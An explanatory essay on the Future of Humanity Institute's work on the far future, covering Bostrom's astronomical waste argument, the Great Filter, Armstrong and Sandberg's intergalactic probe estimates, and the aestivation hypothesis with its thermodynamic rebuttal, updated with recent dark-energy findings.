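# The Future of Humanity Institute's research on the far future and the cosmos, 2012 to 2018

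## Why did an institute concerned with human extinction study the cosmos?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford where philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists studied humanity's long-run prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, then decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* is less one-sided and reports that some former staff also blame the institute for being uncooperative. Throughout its existence, one of FHI's core subjects was existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

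Five people wrote the three papers discussed here. In "Eternity in Six Hours" (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg asked how far a single civilisation could spread between galaxies, and with how few resources. In a paper published in a journal volume dated 2016, Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, a long-time associate of the institute, asked whether advanced civilisations might be lying dormant until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer counterpart of hibernation. In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018), Sandberg, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether we should be surprised to see no sign of other civilisations, given how little we know about the origins of life and intelligence.

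Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives two reasons why the institute studied the cosmos. An essay by Bostrom had made the badness of extinction depend on how large the future could be, so researchers needed to find out how large that was. The presence or absence of other civilisations is also evidence about humanity's own chances of survival. The interest was older than the institute. Hanson (1996) debated why space looks dead in *The Great Filter*, a message to an online discussion list. He was replying to several people, including Bostrom, then a student who signed himself Niklas.

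### The astronomical waste argument

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many human lives could be supported by the starlight that now goes unused. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, holds about 10^13 stars (ten trillion). He borrowed an estimate that advanced nanotechnology could use the resources of each star to perform 10^42 computing operations a second, and supposed that a human brain performs at most 10^17. On these figures, one star could run 10^25 simulated minds at once, and the supercluster could run 10^38. If a life lasts roughly a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 a second.

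Bostrom's second estimate counts only biological humans, so it doesn't depend on whether a simulated mind would be a person. If ten billion people lived around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23, and each second of delay in colonizing it would still lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom thought that making sure we eventually settle space mattered more than settling it soon, because delay would lose far fewer lives than failure. His reasoning is easier to see with some symbols, which are not his. Suppose a settled region would support r lives a year for T years. Settling it d years late loses r × d lives. Raising the probability of ever settling it by p gains p × r × T lives in expectation, that is, weighting each outcome by its probability. The loss equals the gain when d = p × T. Galaxies last for billions of years, so if T is one billion and p is one percentage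 point, d is ten million years. Bostrom himself stated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, which is far longer than any delay we could realistically cause or prevent.

Notice that r has dropped out. The enormous numbers of lives per second do no work in the choice between speed and safety, which turns on how long the future could last. They matter when somebody compares reducing existential risk with a cause whose benefits come in present-day lives, such as medicine or famine relief. They matter too for what people now tend to mean by "astronomical waste". Bostrom's phrase referred to the cost of delay, but the EA Forum's *astronomical waste* entry records that later writers mostly use it for the cost of never expanding at all. (The forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.)

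The argument depends on the ethical premise that an additional good life makes the world better, even where the alternative is that the person never exists. It also assumes that this value adds up across people and doesn't shrink much for being far in the future, though Bostrom allows some leeway on both conditions. Many people reject the premise. On a "person-affecting" view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist or who will exist anyway, and someone who never comes into existence has lost nothing. Bostrom estimated that, on such a view, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a terrible disaster, roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease, but it would not outweigh every other concern.

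Bostrom replied that forecasts of technology have a poor record, so it would be overconfident to give people now alive less than a 1% chance of surviving long enough to share in a settled cosmos. A 1% chance of something astronomically good, he argued, may itself be astronomically good. This reply is shakier than the main argument. It requires that one person's wellbeing can keep rising with resources more or less without limit, and Bostrom concedes that whether it can is "not obvious". It also changes the advice, since people who are ageing now have a reason to want technology to advance quickly as well as safely. If someone holds a person-affecting view and finds the reply unconvincing, the size of the reachable universe will have almost no bearing on how bad they think extinction would be.

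### Four quantities

Grant the premise, and the size of the loss is still open. It depends on four things:

- R, the resources within humanity's reach;
- V, the value obtainable from each unit of those resources;
- A, the chance that nobody else would use them if humanity did not;
- S, the chance that humanity, having escaped the extinction in question, survives long enough to use them.

The expected loss is roughly R × V × A × S. This formula is an interpretation of the three papers, not FHI's own. People tend to forget the last two factors. If aliens with lives as good as ours would otherwise fill the same galaxies, human extinction wastes far less than Bostrom's figures suggest. And if a later catastrophe is almost certain to wipe us out, escaping this one does little to reduce the expected loss.

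The 2013 paper bears mainly on R, the aestivation paper on V, and the 2018 paper on A and S. Some of these quantities are very uncertain. Bostrom later estimated that humanity could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars. According to an EA Forum page on the number of future people, he thought these stars might support a total of around 10^35 biological humans or 10^58 digital minds. V therefore varies by a factor of 10^23 depending only on whether future people are biological or digital. If humanity stays on Earth at roughly its present population for another billion years, the total is about 10^16 people.

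The factors also depend on one another. Bostrom remarked in a footnote to the 2003 essay that the larger the region considered, the less certain we can be that no other civilisation will have reached much of it first. So a larger R tends to mean a smaller A. A and S are also linked, which is more troubling.

### Fermi's question and the Great Filter

Over lunch in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues about extraterrestrials, "Where are they?" The Fermi observation is that nobody has yet detected an alien civilisation. The Fermi question, often called the Fermi paradox, is why this is so in a universe with so many stars. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) counts some 100 billion stars in our galaxy and a similar number of galaxies in the observable universe. Many planetary systems are much older than ours. A civilisation could explore the galaxy with replicators, which are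 machines that build copies of themselves from local materials and send those copies onward. Travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years; at a hundredth, they could do so within perhaps twenty million. Only one civilisation would need to send them, even if most preferred to stay at home.

The economist Robin Hanson, later a research associate of FHI, formulated the version of the puzzle that mattered most to the institute. *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation spreading visibly through space: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and the expansion itself. Among the billion trillion stars in our past universe, nothing seems to have completed all nine.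 At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable, and Hanson called whatever makes it so the Great Filter.

The filter may lie in our past, for instance at the origin of life, or it may lie between us and the stars. If it lies ahead, nearly every civilisation that gets as far as ours fails soon afterwards, and we have no reason to expect better luck. The lack of any sign of other civilisations is evidence only of how difficult the whole path is, so the easier the past steps turn out to be, the more of the difficulty lies ahead. This is why Bostrom hoped that probes to Mars would find "dead rocks and lifeless sands". If life had begun independently on two neighbouring planets, its origin could hardly be the filter. Fossils of something like a trilobite would be worse news than bacteria, because they would rule out more of the early steps as the filter.

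Life's history on Earth doesn't show that the early steps were easy, because every observer lives on a planet where the steps succeeded, however rare such planets may be. The speed of the steps doesn't settle how hard they were either, as an example from Hanson shows. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Success is very unlikely. But in the rare cases where all five open in time, the last two take about a quarter of an hour each, even though one is ten times harder than the other.

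Ordinary catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes could not be a future filter. They might destroy many civilisations, but some would be lucky and could go on to spread. Bostrom's most likely candidate is a technology that almost every advanced civilisation discovers and almost none survives. In *Re: The Great Filter* (1996), Hanson advised becoming "obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios" in that case. An EA Forum page quotes Carl Shulman, who has written several papers with Bostrom, on a difficulty with this advice: if nearly everyone at our stage fails, any precaution that occurs to us probably occurred to them too and did not save them, so noticing the filter and worrying about it would not be enough.

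In terms of the four quantities, a filter in either place makes A large, because few others would be around to use the galaxies. A filter ahead of us also makes S tiny. But Bostrom notes that a filter behind us does not make S large, because the origin of intelligence and its survival might both be improbable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord later questioned whether a filter is needed to explain the silence.

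### Why most galaxies are out of reach

The expansion of the universe limits the resources within reach, and no engineering could change that. The space between distant galaxies is stretching, so a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast (Davis 2025, in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*). Beyond a certain distance, the gap grows by more than one light-year every year. This doesn't violate relativity, because the galaxy is not overtaking light in its own neighbourhood. The expansion is also accelerating, from an unknown cause that cosmologists call dark energy.

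The expansion of the universe limits how far a beam of light can get toward distant galaxies. In the standard model, distances between unbound galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Assuming for simplicity that they already do, a beam sent today would cross about 8.7 billion light-years in its first 12 billion years, measured on a map of the galaxies as they are now. In the next 12 billion years it would travel just as fast, but it would cross only half as much of the map, about 4.3 billion light-years, because everything would be twice as spread out. It would then cross 2.2 billion, then 1.1 billion, and so on, so the total would never exceed about 17 billion light-years, however long the light traveled.

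*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) uses the measured expansion history to calculate that we could reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away if we travelled at light speed. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, fewer than 5% of those we can observe. We see the others only by light that left them long ago. A probe travelling at a steady tenth of light speed could reach only a tenth as far, and so a thousandth of the volume.

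The sphere is slowly shrinking and loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year. Ord estimates that it would take 50 million years to lose 1%, which is also consistent with Bostrom's case for patience. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain within reach, a group of about 55 galaxies, including ours, held together by gravity.

All of this assumes that dark energy stays constant, and cosmologists are less sure of that than they were when Ord wrote. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which has surveyed millions of galaxies, has produced hints that dark energy changes over time. The review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) puts the evidence at up to 4.2 sigma, below the five that physicists usually require for a discovery, and warns that the strength of the evidence depends on which supernova data are added. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026),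 in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, found between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma across several datasets and models. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports a remote possibility that the universe's expansion will reverse and end in a "Big Crunch".

Weaker dark energy might still leave only a finite number of galaxies within reach. Ord's test uses w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 if dark energy is constant. For any steady value between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. Above −1/3, there is no such limit. Below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving a civilisation much less time. Even at light speed, reaching 99% of the galaxies inside Ord's sphere would take about 100 billion years, so the figure of 16.5 billion light-years depends on a forecast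 of how dark energy will behave over several times the present age of the universe.

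## How much of the universe could one civilisation reach?

A flash of light sent today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. A spacecraft is slower than light, and it has to survive the trip and stop at the other end. Allowing for these limits, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated in *Eternity in six hours* that probes could reach up to about four billion galaxies, and that sending one to each would take a few hours of the Sun's energy output.

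Nobody can yet build the machines involved, so the paper uses exploratory engineering, a method it takes from Drexler, to work out which machines known physics permits and future engineers could plausibly build. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that it is much easier to show that physics permits a machine than that engineers could build it, so they rely on two assumptions. They assume that people will eventually be able to do on purpose whatever happens in nature, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. Since cells copy themselves and brains think, they conclude from the first assumption that people will be able to build self-copying machines and artificial intelligence at some point in the next few millennia. The second assumption allows for projects as large as dismantling a planet, because machines can build more machines to do the work.

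### The probe

Each probe carries a replicator, which has to land on something like an asteroid, gather sunlight, mine the rock and build whatever comes next. Armstrong and Sandberg guess that it could weigh 30 grams, though they have no design for one that small. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a large, solar-powered oak that makes more acorns. A gram of DNA can hold about 10^21 bits, so storing the instructions is no obstacle. But an acorn grows in suitable soil and air, while a replicator would start on bare rock in a vacuum. Their upper bound is 500 tons, nearly 17 million times as much, from a design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980 on very cautious assumptions.

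A launcher at home can supply the energy for setting off, but the probe must carry whatever it needs to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg allow it only rockets, although they think a magnetic sail might brake it more cheaply. The rocket equation gives the mass at launch as

m₀ = m₁ × exp(artanh(v/c) / s),

where m₁ is the mass that arrives, v/c is the speed to be lost as a fraction of light speed, and s measures how much push the fuel gives for its mass. They put s at 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. Because s sits inside an exponential, a weak fuel becomes hopeless quite suddenly. Fission can stop 30 grams from half of light speed if the probe starts at about 31 tons. To stop the same 30 grams from 99% of light speed, it would have to start out heavier than Jupiter. The paper therefore pairs each fuel with a speed that it can handle:

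| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Probe's mass at launch | 35 tons | 15 tons | 5 kg |
| Farthest reach (billion light-years) | 4.0 | 7.6 | 13.3 |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Energy for all the launches (joules) | 1.13 × 10^29 | 1.37 × 10^30 | 5.27 × 10^29 |
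| Launch time, 30-gram replicators | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Launch time, 500-ton replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

A fourth option has no braking rocket at all. The expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so one aimed at a sufficiently distant galaxy would drift in almost at rest. (The preprint's kinetic energy for this kind of probe is ten times too high, but its total for the whole launch is right.)

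### Six hours of sunlight

The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a collection of solar collectors orbiting a star and capturing much of its light. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building one from Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. On their assumptions, these panels deliver about three billion watts. A tenth of that power is enough to launch about 33 kilograms of rock off the planet each second, and half of the rock becomes collectors weighing about four kilograms per square metre. After five years there are roughly 670 square kilometres of new collectors, which beam power back to Mercury and speed up the next round. Six such rounds would multiply the original area by nearly 10^17, enough to surround the Sun. In the paper's simulation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the planet disappears in the last four.

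The details make little difference, because the growth is exponential. If each round produced a tenth as much, the job would take nine or ten rounds instead of six.

In the fusion case, sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies requires 1.52 billion probes. Accelerating each 15-ton probe to 80% of light speed takes 9 × 10^20 joules, so the whole fleet needs 1.37 × 10^30 joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The swarm turns a third of this into usable power, and the launchers transfer half of that to the probes. At that rate, supplying the fleet's energy takes 21,600 seconds, which is the six hours in the paper's title.

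The six-hour figure describes the energy needed for the launches rather than a planned schedule. Launching everything in six hours would mean firing about 70,000 fifteen-ton probes every second. Even with an acceleration a million times Earth's gravity, each probe would need a run of some six million kilometres, about sixteen times the distance to the Moon. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that they haven't designed the launching system in any detail, and they mention lasers or particle beams as ways to avoid building long barrels. Their argument doesn't depend on launching so quickly, and a civilisation that used a thousandth of its power on the project would finish in eight months.

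Energy needs scale with mass, so using the heavier replicator, with a 500-ton payload, raises the time needed to collect the energy from six hours to 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale. But a fission-powered fleet carrying these payloads would weigh about 10^20 kilograms, nearly all of it uranium, and the paper estimates that Mercury contains only about 3 × 10^15 kilograms of uranium. Fission therefore works only if replicators turn out to be small.

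Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending a probe directly to each galaxy, rather than spreading from star to star as earlier writers had imagined, because a longer flight takes no more energy than a short one. On arrival, the replicator builds a swarm of its own and sends slower probes to the surrounding stars, so two or three generations of replicators reach nearly every star. Hanson had predicted that a long chain of colonies would evolve to race ahead and burn resources carelessly, but so few generations leave much less opportunity for that.

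### Who could have reached us?

If humans could send probes to other galaxies, civilisations elsewhere could send them here. Armstrong and Sandberg ran the same equations backwards to count the galaxies from which a probe could already have reached us. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from about 2.6 million galaxies. For probes that left five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number is 388 million. Such early departures are plausible because, by one estimate, three quarters of the Milky Way's stars that might host complex life are older than the Sun.

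This makes the Fermi question harder to answer, since an explanation for the silence now has to cover millions of galaxies as well as our own. Sandberg said in *Silence in the sky*, an Oxford University news item about the paper, that the question becomes tougher "by a factor of billions", but the figures in the paper's tables support a smaller increase.

The argument also assumes that somebody would want to go, though Armstrong and Sandberg point out that one group is enough. Some people would like to fill the universe with good lives, and others would want to escape a government or a war. A ruling power with no interest in galaxies might still occupy them to stop such groups from leaving, or to keep another species from getting there first. Armstrong told Oxford University that pre-emption is perhaps the best reason.

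Pre-emption is a good reason to expand, but it makes the silence less puzzling. A civilisation that had stationed probes everywhere to police its rivals could forbid visible activity with a single early decision. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that their result barely affects this "already here" explanation. They also think that a civilisation could take over the galaxies discreetly with little extra effort. Their paper therefore makes it much more surprising that no civilisation has reached us, but adds only somewhat to the surprise of not seeing one.

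### Dust, fuel and the limits of technology

Armstrong and Sandberg name intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable parts of the design. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. To expect one survivor per galaxy, they calculate, a civilisation must launch

R = exp(dAρ)

probes, where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. The exponent is the number of fatal collisions that a probe should expect on the way. For a probe folded down to one square centimetre and sent as far as it can go, the exponent is 3.4 and R is about 31, which they round up to 40.

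If there were ten times more dust, the exponent would be 34 and R would be about 10^15. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that even leaving the Local Group would then become difficult, but their formula doesn't support this. Ten times the dust over a tenth of the distance requires the same 31 probes, so a civilisation could still reach about four million galaxies. Hardly any probes would be lost on the way to the Virgo Cluster, 50 million light-years away. Their conclusion may come from a unit error in the preprint, which gives the greatest distance as "4.09 megaParsecs", barely beyond the Local Group, instead of gigaparsecs. The formula also somewhat overstates the losses, because it ignores how cosmic expansion thins out the dust during the flight.

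Rocket efficiency matters less than one might expect, at least for energy. The fission design assumes that the rocket extracts 90% of the energy theoretically available, while current reactor designs could manage a little over 50%. With 50% in the rocket equation, the probe grows from about 31 tons to about 3,400, which lengthens the launch from half an hour to about two days.

A more serious problem, which "Eternity in Six Hours" doesn't mention, is that the fusion and fission fuels decay. The fusion rocket burns tritium, half of which disappears every 12 years. The fission rocket burns uranium-235, which has a half-life of about 700 million years. Many of the flights would last ten billion years or more, so neither rocket would have any useful fuel left for braking. The fusion rocket could instead use deuterium and helium-3, which are both stable and release slightly more energy when they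 fuse. The fission rocket is harder to fix. It could carry thorium, which lasts far longer, but the probe would have to breed fuel from it on arrival, with almost no spare mass for the equipment. The 50% design therefore probably fails as described for the most distant targets, though a civilisation that could build the rest of the project would be unlikely to depend on it.

Technology might also be more limited than the paper assumes. Perhaps nobody can automate everything, or keep a machine working for a billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that such a limit would have to apply to every species. That is a fair reply about aliens, because we would expect to see signs of even one species that escaped the limit. But it doesn't help estimate humanity's own future, because a limit on every species would also apply to us.

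The lower a civilisation's maximum speed, the fewer galaxies it could reach. Ord's figures imply that at a steady tenth of light speed it could reach about 20 million. Below about 2% of light speed, the number would depend on how many galaxies happen to lie near ours. A civilisation that couldn't exceed about 0.2% might never leave the Milky Way, but it would still have some hundreds of billions of stars within reach.

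### Is there any hurry?

Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast all the way and lose speed as they go. Ord considers a craft that stops along the way and accelerates again, which keeps its average speed close to its top speed. At half the speed of light, it would travel a little over eight billion light-years, twice as far as the coasting probe, and so reach about eight times as many galaxies. Somebody would have to build a new launcher at each stop.

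He also calculated that about three galaxies slip out of reach every year. A delay of a billion years would lose about 20% of the total, and ten billion years about 80%. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues against haste because these proportions matter more than the absolute numbers. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the craft, or the chance of surviving to launch them, by one part in five billion. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that had to choose between launching the paper's fission probes now and its antimatter probes a billion years later should wait, because the antimatter probes reach 36 times as many galaxies. The only argument against waiting is the fear that someone else will get there first, which Armstrong considers the best reason to go at all.

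The parts of a civilisation this size couldn't all stay in contact. Ord notes that anyone who travels more than about eight billion light-years from Earth can never return or send a message home. Most of the volume within reach lies beyond that distance, and the values of settlers there might drift until the founders would no longer recognise them as their own. "Reach" in these calculations means only that something sent from here arrives, whether or not what is done there is what the senders wanted.

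### If dark energy is fading

The evidence that dark energy is changing has weakened somewhat since the early reports. García-García, Ferreira and Wolf (2026), in *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy*, report that DESI's 4.2 sigma fell to 3.2 when researchers recalibrated the supernova data behind it. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, then combined the full six years of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate census of galaxies and supernovae, with data from DESI and the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. They found a deviation of 3.0 sigma. Leaving out any one type of evidence gave between 2.3 and 3.2, so the hint doesn't depend on the supernovae alone. Cosmologists disagree about how seriously to take it. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling that she is "very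 convinced" the universe may be expanding differently than expected, while one analysis that García-García and colleagues cite finds no evidence of change.

Abbott and colleagues describe dark energy by the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Their best fit has w₀ = −0.82 and wₐ = −0.63. If w stayed at today's value of −0.82, light leaving now could reach roughly 23 billion light-years instead of 16.5 billion, and between two and three times as many galaxies would be within that distance.

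If the formula continued to hold, w would rise past −1/3 once distances had grown to about 1.8 times today's, perhaps ten billion years from now. The limit on how far a civilisation could reach would then disappear.

It would be rash to rely on that, because the formula is a convenient summary of the past and nothing in physics requires dark energy to follow it in future. García-García and colleagues show that very different theories fit the observations equally well, because the data cover only a small part of the range over which the theories differ. They expect the next generation of surveys to leave much of this ambiguity unresolved. Better measurements may show that dark energy is changing without showing where the change will end. If the universe eventually collapsed, a civilisation would have less time instead of more space to reach.

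Even a universe with no limit might not offer unlimited resources. Ord points out that most matter may have decayed before a traveller reached it, and that an expanding civilisation would eventually run into others. The number of galaxies available would then depend much more on how rare civilisations are than on cosmic expansion.

### From galaxies to lives

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that a civilisation could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars with probes travelling at half the speed of light, and 2 × 10^20 with probes travelling at 99% of it. Both figures match Armstrong and Sandberg's counts of reachable galaxies, at about 50 billion stars per galaxy. In his 2003 essay on astronomical waste, Bostrom had counted only the 10^13 stars of the Virgo Supercluster, so the new estimates were 600,000 and 20 million times larger.

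Bostrom supposed that one star in ten has a planet that humans could live on or make habitable, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. If a life lasts a century, the stars reached by the faster probes could support about 10^35 lives. Ord estimates that between 10^21 and 10^23 stars are within reach of light, a hundredfold uncertainty that is larger than the difference between Bostrom's star counts for his two probe speeds. Bostrom's figure for digital lives uses the same stars but is far larger because of his assumptions about how much computing a civilisation could do with each star's energy.

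## Would waiting for a colder universe make the future larger still?

Bostrom's figure of 10^58 digital lives depends on how much computing a civilisation gets from each joule of energy. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argued that a civilisation that waited long enough for the universe to cool might get 10^30 times as much computing from the same resources. Under their aestivation hypothesis, older civilisations may already be waiting, which would explain why nobody has seen them. If the paper's physics is right, V, the value obtainable from each unit of resources, could be far larger than Bostrom assumed.

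### The cost of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost. A computer that erases one bit by releasing heat into surroundings at temperature T must spend at least

E = kT ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The afterglow of the Big Bang keeps empty space at about 2.7 K. At that temperature, one joule can erase about 4 × 10^22 bits.

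As the universe expands, the afterglow of the Big Bang cools, its temperature halving each time distances double. With a doubling about every 12 billion years, a hundred doublings take 1.2 trillion years and cool it by a factor of about 10^30. The cooling ends there because the horizon of an accelerating universe gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature. Sandberg and colleagues put this final temperature at 2.67 × 10^-30 K and the wait at 1.4 trillion years. One joule could then erase about 4 × 10^52 bits, roughly 10^30 times as many as today. By this estimate, the Earth's mass, converted into energy, could eventually erase more bits than the whole observable universe could today.

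Much computing can be done without erasing bits. A computer can store every intermediate step, copy out the answer and then run backwards to its starting state. But it still has to erase bits to correct errors and to prepare fresh memory, so any civilisation would have to use some energy on erasure.

A working civilisation also couldn't get the full benefit of the cold, because it warms itself. Sandberg and colleagues imagine one that fills a supercluster about 160 million light-years in radius. Its temperature varies with the fourth root of its power, so it must cut its power to a sixteenth to halve its temperature. Near the universe's final temperature, it would take about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. They consider 10^-8 K a more realistic operating temperature. Below that, errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling, which cooling doesn't prevent. One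 joule at 10^-8 K erases about 10^31 bits, only about 3 × 10^8 times as many as at today's background temperature.

Even in that case, using up the supercluster's ordinary matter would take 5.7 × 10^44 years, and protons may decay long before then. To use it up within 10^33 years, the civilisation would have to use as much power as a dim red dwarf star emits, which would keep it at 7.6 × 10^-6 K.

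| Working temperature | Bits erased per joule | Gain over today | Total bits erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K (today) | 4 × 10^22 | none | 10^85 |
| 7.6 × 10^-6 K (finishing before protons decay) | 1.4 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^5 | 10^90 |
| 10^-8 K (the "more realistic" case) | 10^31 | 3 × 10^8 | 10^93 |
| 2.67 × 10^-30 K (the final temperature) | 4 × 10^52 | 10^30 | 10^115 |

(The paper gives a total of 10^80 for the proton-decay case, but its own figures for power and temperature imply 10^90.) A gain of several hundred thousand times would still be enormous, but it is far smaller than 10^30.

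### Six assumptions and a prediction

To explain the silence, the hypothesis needs six assumptions:

1. Some civilisations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. They can expand over large volumes and control what is there.
3. They have solved their internal coordination problems, so no faction starts spending early.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilisations.
5. At least some mature civilisations choose to wait.
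6. Waiting is largely invisible.

Sandberg and colleagues find the first two likely, partly because of the 2013 paper on intergalactic settlement, and admit that the third and fourth are hard to judge. The fifth isn't enough by itself, since the explanation would fail if even one civilisation chose not to wait. They reply that a civilisation with resources to protect would leave machines on guard, which might stop younger species from launching replicators. The explanation therefore depends at least as much on these machines as on civilisations choosing to wait. If such guards exist, the galaxies around us already have an owner, and humanity could expect little of the future that Bostrom described, even if waiting would allow far more computing per joule.

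The hypothesis also makes a prediction that astronomers can test. A sleeping civilisation loses any matter that drifts out of reach in the meantime, so it has a reason to suppress the processes that waste matter. Bostrom had counted starlight as the waste in 2003, but a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass in its lifetime. Black holes are a bigger loss, taking about 2.5% of the matter that goes into stars. A civilisation could reduce this loss by scattering dust through gas clouds so that they broke up into smaller stars, but we would then see fewer bright blue stars. Moving a galaxy out of the path of a collision would be easier to detect, because doing so over a billion years would give off as much power as 500 trillion Suns.

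Nobody has seen engineering on that scale, so Sandberg and colleagues conclude that no nearby aestivators want to save dark matter or gather as much mass as possible in one place. Civilisations that care only about ordinary matter could still be nearby, because their losses would be too small to justify much visible effort. Astronomers would have very little to look for in that case.

### Why there may be no need to wait

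Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argued in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the hypothesis gets the thermodynamics wrong. The aestivation paper had used the physicist Charles Bennett's work on reversible computing.

Erasing a random bit moves its disorder, which physicists measure as entropy, to another system, because total entropy never falls. The background radiation already has as much entropy as its energy allows, so it can absorb more only if it also receives heat. The colder the radiation is, the less heat is required per bit. The Landauer limit describes this case. But a system below its maximum entropy can absorb the disorder without any extra energy. Its distance from the maximum is its negentropy, and erasing one bit this way uses one bit of negentropy at any temperature.

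An everyday example, which is not theirs, is an engine running on the temperature difference between a litre of water at 80°C and another at 20°C. The engine could power a machine that erases bits and puts the waste heat into the cooler litre. By the time both litres reached 50°C, an ideal machine would have erased about 4 × 10^24 bits. The water would contain as much energy as before, and the number of bits erased doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky.

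Sandberg and colleagues had mentioned that a civilisation could use an ordered system instead of energy, but they assumed that creating one would take work unless the civilisation found one "naturally untapped". Bennett and colleagues answer that the present universe is full of these systems, such as hot stars in cold space. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson compares negentropy to savings that you can withdraw early without a penalty.

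According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting pays only after a civilisation has met two conditions. It must have taken control of all the matter it can reach, so that it can prevent any wasteful exchange of heat. It must also have used up every difference within that matter, leaving everything at a single temperature. The remaining resource is then the difference between the matter, at temperature T_R, and the sky, at temperature T. An engine working between them can erase

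N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits, where C is the matter's heat capacity, which they treat as constant. For matter at 300 K, the expression in brackets is about 105 with today's sky and about 10^32 with the final one. A greedy civilisation that used each small drop in the sky's temperature as it came would gain almost nothing after the first round. If it acted ten times as often, each round would yield only a hundredth as much. A patient one would collect the full amount at the end.

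This removes the reason for aliens to be quiet now, but not the bonus from a colder sky. In Bennett and colleagues' model, a civilisation could compute today, store the waste heat and still collect the bonus in a trillion years, provided the heat doesn't leak out. So V might be far larger than today's temperatures suggest, without anyone having to lie dormant until then. Bennett and colleagues doubt that the bonus would survive a more realistic model, with real limits on insulation and ever fewer photons to carry heat away. They also concede that if the background radiation can absorb only a limited amount, both the original argument and their rebuttal might fail.

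Sandberg confirmed that the rebuttal had summarised his argument fairly. He and his co-authors don't seem to have published a reply. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, cites the rebuttal and treats the case for waiting as disputed. He proposes looking instead for civilisations that compute today in the cold outer parts of planetary systems, where a joule at 10 K erases thirty times as many bits as at room temperature. He also describes a disagreement about which resource would be scarce. A radiator needs about 425 square metres to shed one watt at 12 K, compared with about a thousandth of a square metre at 300 K, so a civilisation with less building material than energy to spare might prefer to compute at higher temperatures.

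Gurses (2026) calculates in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* that a civilisation confined within one cosmic horizon can carry out at most about 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations, no matter when it performs them, because the horizon can hold only a finite amount of entropy. The limit is the same whether the entropy goes into heat or ordered matter. It is well above the 10^115 of the coldest case in the aestivation paper, but it makes V finite, provided dark energy stays constant.

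### Surviving the wait

Sandberg and colleagues say that their multiplier strengthens the astronomical waste argument because there is more to lose. They also grant that a species still at risk of destroying itself has good reason to discount the far future. They don't calculate how safe a civilisation would have to be for waiting to be worthwhile, but the calculation is short.

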